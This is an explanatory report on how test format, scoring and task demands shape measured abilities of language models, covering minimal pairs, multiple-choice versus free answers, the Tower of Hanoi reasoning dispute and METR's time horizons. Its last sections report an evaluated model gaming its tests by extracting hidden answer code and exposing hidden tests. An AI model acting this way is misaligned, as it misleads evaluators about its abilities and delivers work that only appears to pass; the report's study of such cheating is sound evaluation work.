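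The reply answers the claim that the models had not learned the constructions, but it doesn't show that they can look at one sentence and say whether something is wrong with it, as people can in Dentella's test. A sentence's probability alone isn't enough to decide this, because a long or unusual sentence gets a low probability even if it has no errors. The two groups therefore measured different things. Minimal pairs suit a researcher who wants to know whether text alone can teach a system English agreement, but a publisher who wants a model to mark faulty sentences needs the direct question.

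The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People who lose track of a sentence can recover with more time, but a language model always runs the same computation on the same text. Katzir therefore holds that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault", and that more time or resources would not help.

Hu and Levy reply that a model can correct its errors after seeing a few worked examples or writing out its reasoning before it answers. Neither changes what the model learned in training. The experimental model that switched from "jars" to "glow sticks" after more internal steps also counts against Katzir's claim about time. His point about computation is sound, and a wrong answer is a real fact about the model. But a wrong answer to one form of question doesn't prove that the model lacks the distinction, because the same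 model can respect it elsewhere. Hu and Levy propose treating the probabilities as the competence and the answers as the performance.

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, think that even the probabilities underestimate what a model has learned. They recorded the internal states of Llama and Qwen models processing minimal pairs, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from those states whether a sentence was acceptable. The probe scored 97% on syntax. When the researchers asked the models which sentence was better, the score was 56%, where guessing would get 50%. The score based on probabilities fell in between.

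The 97% needs careful interpretation because the probe was trained on the distinction being tested and the language model wasn't. To check whether a probe can succeed by recognising particular sentences, He and colleagues train a second probe on random numbers and lower the first probe's score if the second does well. This control doesn't show that the model uses the information the first probe found. The probe's result is therefore stronger evidence about what the model's internal states contain than about what the model can do.

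Their comparison of base models with chat versions, which have had further training to follow instructions, is more useful to testers. This training hardly changed the probe's scores, but it made the models considerably better at answering the question about grammar. That is consistent with the question having caused part of the earlier failure, and it suggests that being asked puts a modern chatbot at less of a disadvantage than it did GPT-3. Testers of such systems may have to rely on asking anyway. OpenAI stopped letting users obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models shortly before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

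### Limited memory or a misunderstood task

The n-back task is a standard test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The test-taker sees a series of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the 1-back version this is the previous letter, and in the 2-back version it is the one before that. The task gets harder as n increases.

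GPT-3.5 did worse on 2-back and 3-back, and Gong and colleagues (2024) argued that, like people, it had limited working memory. Hu and Lewis (2025) doubted this explanation in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*. They tested open models that ranged from poor to good at the task, and concluded that the poor results came at least partly from models misunderstanding the task or failing to keep to it as the series went on. They also tried other instructions and tested the best model on versions up to 10-back.

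A model that misunderstands the task can appear to have a memory limit. If it always compares a letter with the one directly before it, it will do perfectly on 1-back and badly on 2-back and 3-back. Raising the difficulty can't by itself separate the two explanations, because the wrong rule gives the right answers on 1-back. The tester has to look at the errors. If the model reports a match on a 2-back trial whenever two neighbouring letters are the same, it remembers the letters well enough but is doing the wrong task. "At least partly" also allows for a real memory limit, which would show up in models that clearly follow the right rule and still fail as the distance grows.

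### Multiple choice and free answers

So far the easier format has mostly shown more skill than the harder one. Multiple-choice scores often overstate the skill a test-taker can use. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models recordings lasting from ten minutes to more than two hours, and asked the same questions with four answer options and with none. Other AI models graded the open-ended answers against a list of required points, so an answer could earn partial credit.

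For five commercial models from Google and Alibaba, the researchers compared the two results for each model on each question. They counted a free answer as a pass if it earned at least 80% of the credit and as a fail if it earned at most 20%. About 39% of the pairs fell in between and they set these aside. The others divided as follows:

| | Free answer passed | Free answer failed |
|---|---|---|
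| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

When the formats disagreed, multiple choice gave the better result about three times as often as free answers. One question asked when the first customer testimonial began in a ten-and-a-half-minute recording. All five models chose the right time, 08:12, from four options. Without the options, they gave times from 01:14 to 08:44, and none was within the five seconds the graders allowed. Two models quoted the testimonial's opening words exactly but gave the wrong time for them.

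The models evidently understood what the question was about. Given the options, they could recognise the right time or rule out the others, but they couldn't produce it without them. Scores fell most on questions about when something happened, where the models kept only 53% of their multiple-choice score in free answers. Models did badly at counting in both formats, so the lack of options doesn't explain those failures.

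The 6% shows that options can also mislead. On one question about the gist of a recording, all five models answered correctly in their own words but got the multiple-choice version wrong, four of them by choosing a more dramatic option. Hu and Frank mention a related result by Peter West and colleagues, in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them. The wrong options in that study were deliberately close to the right ones. Whether choosing is easier than writing therefore depends on how tempting the wrong options are.

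### Correcting for guessing

Some of the advantage of multiple choice is luck, and a standard correction estimates how much. Suppose that a test-taker knows the answer to some questions and guesses blindly at the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Then:

share known = (score − g) / (1 − g)

The five commercial models averaged 68.6% in multiple choice and 47.6% for free answers. With four options, the guessing rate g is 25%, so the formula gives a corrected multiple-choice score of (68.6 − 25) / 75, or 58%. Guessing could therefore account for about half of the 21-point difference.

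However, good guessers don't choose at random. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the questions and options without any recording, and it chose correctly 41% of the time. If the audio models could do the same without listening, g should be 41%, and the formula gives 47%, almost exactly their average for free answers. The match is partly a coincidence, since GPT-5.4 is a different model and the free answers could earn partial credit. Still, the formula's result depends heavily on what a test-taker can work out from the questions and options alone.

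GPT-5.4 without the recording serves as a control, like Samuel and Bryant's third group of children. As a further check, Huang and colleagues asked sets of three questions about a sound they had inserted, removed or altered. The first question asked where the change was, and the second asked what the speakers were discussing at that point. Models that found the place answered the second question correctly 48% of the time, compared with 45% for those that missed it, so most of the right answers didn't depend on finding the place. The researchers score each set only up to the first mistake, which lowers the average score for random guessing from 25% to 10.9%.

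In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 77% of the questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four.

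The contrast looks dramatic, but someone who tossed a coin for every true-or-false question would solve half of them, and so reach at least 50% on the first measure without any knowledge. The scores for the separate formats are more informative:

| Format | Solved by GLM4-9B | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 63% | 25% |
| Multiple choice (if all have four options) | 48% | 30 to 38% |
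| Open question | 27% | 27% |
| Fill in the blank | 25% | 25% |

The range for multiple choice depends on whether a model that guesses correctly on one wording also guesses correctly on the others. After correcting for guessing, models show no more knowledge on true-or-false questions than on open ones. They still do somewhat better on multiple choice, perhaps because they can recognise answers they can't produce, or rule out bad options.

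GLM4-9B's 12% should be compared with the 25% it scored on fill-in-the-blank questions, its worst format, because no model can solve more questions in all four formats than it solves in its worst one. It could therefore answer about half of the questions it completed as a blank in every other format too. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the rewriting, since human checkers found that only 92% of the rewritten questions they examined kept the original answer.

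A larger version of the model, GLM4-32B, solved 26% of the questions in all four formats and 90% in at least one. Of the questions solved in at least one format, the share solved in all four rose from 16% to 29%. This is consistent with stronger models depending less on format, but doesn't prove it, because a model with more knowledge will pass more of the hard formats even if they remain just as demanding. For the same reason, a constant demand lowers a strong model's score by fewer percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on several formats also made answers more consistent, while further training on multiple choice alone did not.

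### Labels, brackets and the order of options

Two multiple-choice tests with the same questions and options can give different results if the options are in a different order. Earlier researchers found that models favour certain positions in the list, so moving the right answer from B to D can change the score. A common remedy is to ask each question several times with the options rotated through the positions.

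Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, show that controlling for the order of the options isn't enough to make scores reliable. They gave seven models questions about images, controlled for option order, and varied the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after each label, and the separator between options (a line break, comma or semicolon). None of the 48 resulting layouts changes what a question means. On one set of questions, the model LLaVA-OV ranked second from last in one layout and first in another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 percentage points.

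Part of the cause is how software divides text into tokens. Some systems split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the list contains no separate "A" token, although the model has to answer "A". Several models did worse in layouts where this happened. Gemma-3, whose software always keeps the letter as a separate token, varied least. A person taking the test would hardly notice the brackets.

Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to layout. On one set of questions, the smaller Gemma-3 model's accuracy ranged from 32.3% to 36.3% across the layouts, and the larger one's from 41.8% to 47.7%. The larger model's range is also wider in log odds (0.24 against 0.18), so the difference isn't an artifact of measuring in percentage points. Hu and Frank's finding that task demands affect larger models less therefore doesn't hold for every change of format.

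Nor is there one format that always brings out the most. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two ways of running a multiple-choice test on 22 models. In one, the model sees lettered options and picks a letter. In the other, it sees only the question, and the tester checks which answer's text it finds most probable as a continuation, with an adjustment for length. These are four of the eight sets of questions, with the average accuracy of all the models:

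| Questions | Pick a letter | Most probable text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (how a story continues) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Testing HellaSwag only with letters would make the models look little better than guessers, who score 25%. Testing ARC-Challenge only by the probability of the text would also underestimate them. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of task. Language models learn to continue stories in training, and having to answer with a letter makes that task harder. But a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense if the model can't see the answer options. Including up to ten worked examples in the prompt reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

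Testers can't always tell in advance which format is least demanding, which complicates the advice to use it. Lee and colleagues found that human-written rules for choosing a format often lowered scores, so they trained a small model to choose one for each question. Scores rose, but by their description the small model also receives the index of the answer. If this is the index of the correct answer, some of the improvement may come from information that no test-taker should have.

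Trying many formats and reporting the best score has a similar drawback, because with 48 layouts, one will do well partly by chance. A tester can avoid this by choosing the layout on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

### When the scorer misreads the answer

A model's score can also change with the prompt because of how the tester marks its answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right under each of two prompts. It always answers in figures, such as "$1.50", under the first prompt, but under the second it writes a third of its right answers in words, such as "a dollar fifty". A program that accepts only figures will score the model at 60% under the first prompt and 40% under the second. The tester will conclude that the model is sensitive to prompts, although only the wording of its answers has changed.

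For this reason, Liu and colleagues score free answers by showing three other AI models the question, the expected answer and the response, then taking the majority verdict. They call matching answers to a fixed text too brittle. On a sample of 200 responses, the automatic scores agreed with human judges 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues tell their AI graders to convert times before comparing them, because one model may write 08:42 and another 522.64 seconds, and a strict text comparison would count one of these as wrong.

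Neither group measured how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from strict matching. To find out, a tester could score the same set of responses twice, once by matching and once by meaning. Any difference between prompts that disappears when responses are scored by meaning came from the scoring. Some differences would surely remain. Rosenthal and colleagues checked whether models were failing to follow the instruction to reply with a label, and found that this didn't explain why rankings changed with the layout.

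## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over reasoning models

Most of the questions in those tests had short answers. When an answer takes hundreds of steps, a model can know how to work it out and still fail because of one slip. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working, called thinking, before they answer. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the result as proof that even these models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data. Critics replied that the Apple researchers had mostly tested whether a model could type out a very long answer without a mistake.

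### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers chose puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks must move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and a disk may never rest on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space between them and must swap sides. They can only slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
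- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, two stacks of blocks must become a single stack in a given order, and only the top block of a stack can move.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an answer failed if it contained one illegal move.

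On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the point of collapse, although most of the token budget was still unused.

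Shojaee and colleagues then put solution procedures for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompts. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one, but the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that the models have trouble both finding logical steps and carrying them out.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers say that the standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the models' training data, so supplying it may have given the models no new information. They answer that Checker Jumping is less familiar and gave the same result. But the procedure they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries every move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the right moves.

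### What an extra disk adds

To move n disks, you move the upper n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the n − 1 disks onto it. This method works for any number of disks, but the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, from 7 for three disks to 4,095 for twelve.

The extra moves are part of what is being tested if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure without error. If it is meant to measure whether the model understands the method, they are a task demand, separate from the skill being measured. A model that lacks either understanding or reliability will fail the puzzles with the most disks, so its failure doesn't show which one it lacks.

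A short calculation shows how much length alone can do. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, that errors are independent of one another, and that it never corrects one. Then:

P(flawless solution) = p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
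| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.1% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would solve most eight-disk puzzles and almost no twelve-disk ones, with the same understanding of the puzzle. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so scores fall suddenly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3%, and a model with that success rate would fail all of 25 attempts about 43% of the time. A steady error rate could therefore explain the drop.

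A constant error rate per move doesn't explain everything in the paper. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 moves, which suggests an accuracy of around 99% per move. At that accuracy, a model would solve only 73% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its error rate therefore seems to have been higher on larger puzzles. One possible reason is that the models checked less as they wrote out long solutions, which would fit the drop in thinking.

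Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether chance caused the collapse. The software normally picks each token partly at random, so the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token. It still collapsed, at eight disks rather than nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause but not slips on individual moves, since the most probable token can be wrong.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and a program

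Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment he wrote with the AI model Claude Opus. He first objected that the longer solutions didn't fit into the models' budget of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens, but a thirteen-disk solution takes 82,000. In one published transcript, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above twelve disks from their paper.

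The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the whole solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early without reaching the limit. Some did, but stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and with eight disks the simulator found the first wrong move at around move 40 or 50. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a similar failure by Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves to solve. The model's first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and it kept making invalid moves until move 63, where its output described the puzzle as solved.

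Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the researchers had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They add that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and typically made their first error at about the fourth of 11 moves.

Impossible puzzles and length can't explain those early failures. In one attempt with just two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected several legal moves as violations. It then accepted a solution in which an actor stood on the far bank with the other actor's agent while her own agent was still on the near bank. The model misapplied the rule, which is better evidence of poor reasoning than anything in the Tower of Hanoi results.

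For his last main test, Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. He had too few trials for reliable statistics, and the Apple researchers had tested only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Asking for a program also means that adding disks no longer makes the task harder, because the same program solves the puzzle for three disks or 15. And since the program is a standard exercise, a model may produce it from memory. Lawsen's result is good evidence that the models can produce the method, but it doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves or that they can carry it out move by move.

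Shojaee and colleagues reject any use of programs or other tools in this test. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. The comparison only partly supports them, because a student who wrote the software without having memorised it would also show understanding.

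### Fairer puzzles and shorter answers

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. With a four-person boat, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four holds two pairs, so one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time and return together after each trip. Actors always stay with their own agents, so the rule never restricts a move. The solution needs 197 crossings, but every round trip follows the same pattern. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty in this puzzle.

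The 100-pair result still shows that a long answer doesn't by itself make a model fail, since Gemini could write nearly 200 correct moves when each one was easy. Failure also depends on how likely the model is to get each step wrong.

For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that output limits were not the only problem. This is fair, but their test doesn't rule out accumulated slips. An eight-disk puzzle needs 255 correct moves in a row, and at a fixed error rate per move, the chance of getting them all right is the same in one answer or in fifty.

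Splitting up the task may also have added a difficulty. A model that resumes partway has to work out the next move from the positions of the disks, whereas a model that writes the whole solution can continue the pattern it has begun. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they did worse still and began to struggle at four disks, which need only 15 moves. Most of their moves were legal, but they went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

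### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split up the puzzle so that each request covered a single move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

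A solver that can see the previous move needs only a simple rule to solve the puzzle for any even number of disks. On every other turn, it moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On the turns in between, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Meyerson and colleagues gave several models the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, asked for a single move, and found that adding disks hardly changed how often the models got the move wrong. This is the clearest evidence that a larger puzzle isn't harder to understand.

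Even a small error rate would ruin a long solution, so their software asked for each move several times. It accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other, and it threw out overlong or badly formatted responses. If the model is right with probability p, the errors are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability:

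P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. In the actual run, the system made no errors, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

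GPT-4.1 mini achieved this result with a scaffold that kept track of the position, divided the work and counted the votes. The result is evidence against the idea that models can't follow the steps of an algorithm, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could find the strategy or carry out a long solution unaided.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the length of the answer instead. The puzzle always has ten disks, and the model must write only the first c moves, with an explicit rule for which disk to move. Accuracy falls as c grows, along the curve the authors expected if small random errors accumulate. The good fit doesn't rule out every other cause, but the fixed number of disks means that larger puzzles can't explain the decline.

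*LEAD* (2026) uses a format that could help identify the slips. The model must write each move and the resulting position, so a researcher can see whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the dispute confused planning with execution, or carrying out a plan. They designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list that pairs common words with numbers, then receives words one at a time, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total.

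Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without thinking, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model can therefore fail at execution even when it has the plan and the knowledge it needs.

Models in this task made more mistakes after the researchers inserted wrong totals into their earlier answers, even when the models were very large. Qwen3's reasoning versions were not affected. The effect matters less for the Tower of Hanoi score, because a single uncorrected mistake in the final list of moves already makes the answer wrong. It could still do harm earlier, if one mistake in the model's thinking leads to others.

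The researchers also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single response and be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% per step, so the three models would look almost identical on a test of single steps.

This also means that small improvements can move the point of collapse a long way, so the sizes at which models failed in early 2025 are a poor guide to where later models fail. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro's thinking grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had found that effort shrank. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits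 in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It again attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound as each added disk doubles the length of the solution.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions, even with enough room and a procedure to follow. Their critics have not overturned that finding. But the Tower of Hanoi results don't support the broader claim that the models had stopped reasoning at eight disks, because a model that understood the puzzle perfectly but got one move in a hundred wrong would also fail more than nine times in ten at that size. The results on small River Crossing puzzles are better evidence for a claim about reasoning, at least for the models in that study.

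Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and the programs he had the models write are a good reason to think they had learned how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. But he went too far in treating the failures as sensible decisions to keep answers short, since many of the answers contained illegal moves.

Which test is better depends on what the model will have to do. A company that lets a model write and run code can accept the program as a pass, because the computer will carry out the moves. Writing the program is much weaker evidence that a model can work through 500 insurance claims, where each decision takes judgement and the procedure can't be reduced to code. One mistake per hundred decisions would leave about five claims decided wrongly, even if the model could explain the rules perfectly.

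A ladder could measure the two skills separately if testers varied the number of moves and the number of disks independently. They could ask for the first 50 moves of puzzles with six, eight and ten disks, and then for the first 50, 200 and 800 moves of the ten-disk puzzle. They should also record where the first error occurs, because a model that fails at move 5 and one that fails at move 500 could both score zero. Ladders that order tasks by how long they take people have a similar problem, since longer tasks usually have more steps that can go wrong.

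## METR's ladder of tasks timed on people

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ranks software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and tests which ones an AI agent can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

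Human time serves only as a unit of difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

### From timed attempts to a curve

The original ladder had 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. One of these, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The last seven, called RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

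To time the longer tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average, and gave bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Ignoring failed attempts can make a hard task look too short, because the people who would have taken the longest never finished. But many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as giving up early to start on a better-paying task.

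Each model attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a pass or a fail, and where a task had a graded score, METR set the pass mark by human results. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = logistic(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles the one for ability, difficulty and demand at the start of this report, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. It has no term for task demand, so if confusing instructions or a poor scaffold make a model fail, its horizon comes out shorter.

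### What a row of zeros hides

The advantage of a ladder is clearest for models that fail every hard task. These are the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Tasks of 1 to 30 seconds | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
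| GPT-4o | 98% | 30% | 0% |

A tester who used only the eight-hour tasks would have seen no progress across these four models, and would then have been surprised when o3, a later OpenAI model, passed 40% of its attempts at them. The shorter tasks had shown the improvement long before.

Pass/fail scoring adds to the problem. To pass a RE-Bench task, a model had to match the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it, so an attempt that got most of the way to that score counted the same as one that made no progress.

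### Reading a slope from two points

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Two points are enough to work out the whole curve. The following is arithmetic based on METR's figures and not a measurement:

- An 80% chance of success is 1.39 in log odds, and a 50% chance is 0.
- 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long as 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings.
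- The slope is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 log odds per doubling of task length.
- A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the log odds fall to −0.70, which is a 33% chance of success.

Each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by about a third. This decline is gentler than in the Tower of Hanoi, where one more disk roughly squared the chance of success. One reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 33% for Opus 4.5 is likewise an average, and the model might always complete one 16-hour task and never another.

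The estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is also very uncertain. METR (2026) gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve, so it isn't an independent check.

A few failures on very easy tasks can make a model look better at long ones, because a logistic curve can account for those failures only by flattening out, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) took the results of the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

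### Running out of rungs

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, and the upper end of its confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

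Only five of the 228 tasks run to 16 hours or longer, and none is longer than 30 hours. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could say only that the horizon was "at least 16 hours". METR also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. To find where a model's success falls to 50%, a tester needs tasks that the model often fails. Like a score of zero, a near-perfect score doesn't show how far the model's ability lies outside the range of the tasks.

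Near the top of the ladder, a handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. A few RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, account for almost all the difference. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

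METR has since begun to use other kinds of test. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September (METR, 2026) relied on five tasks, including a restricted version of an AI research contest and a set of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The 16-hour limit is therefore a limit of the January suite rather than of the method.

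### When the model cheats

Longer tasks don't help if the tester can't decide what counts as a pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

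| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

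The usual rule of counting shortcuts as failures makes sense for a company that needs the work done properly, since a program that only fools the tests is useless. But it may underestimate the model's capability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. Counting the shortcut as a success, however, credits the model with a solution it never produced. Finding the hidden code takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to test, though an evaluator worried about hacking would want to know about it.

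Leaving the attempts out weakened the estimate, because METR then had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the horizon. The remaining tasks constrained the estimate so little that its upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again would be a more direct check. If the model then solved them without cheating, that would show that the usual rule had hidden a real ability.

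### How much effort goes into elicitation

METR first tests each new model on a small set of practice tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures that seem unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. They keep the two sets separate to avoid tuning the scaffold to the tasks that count. Afterwards they look for cheating and check whether the model had a large enough token budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

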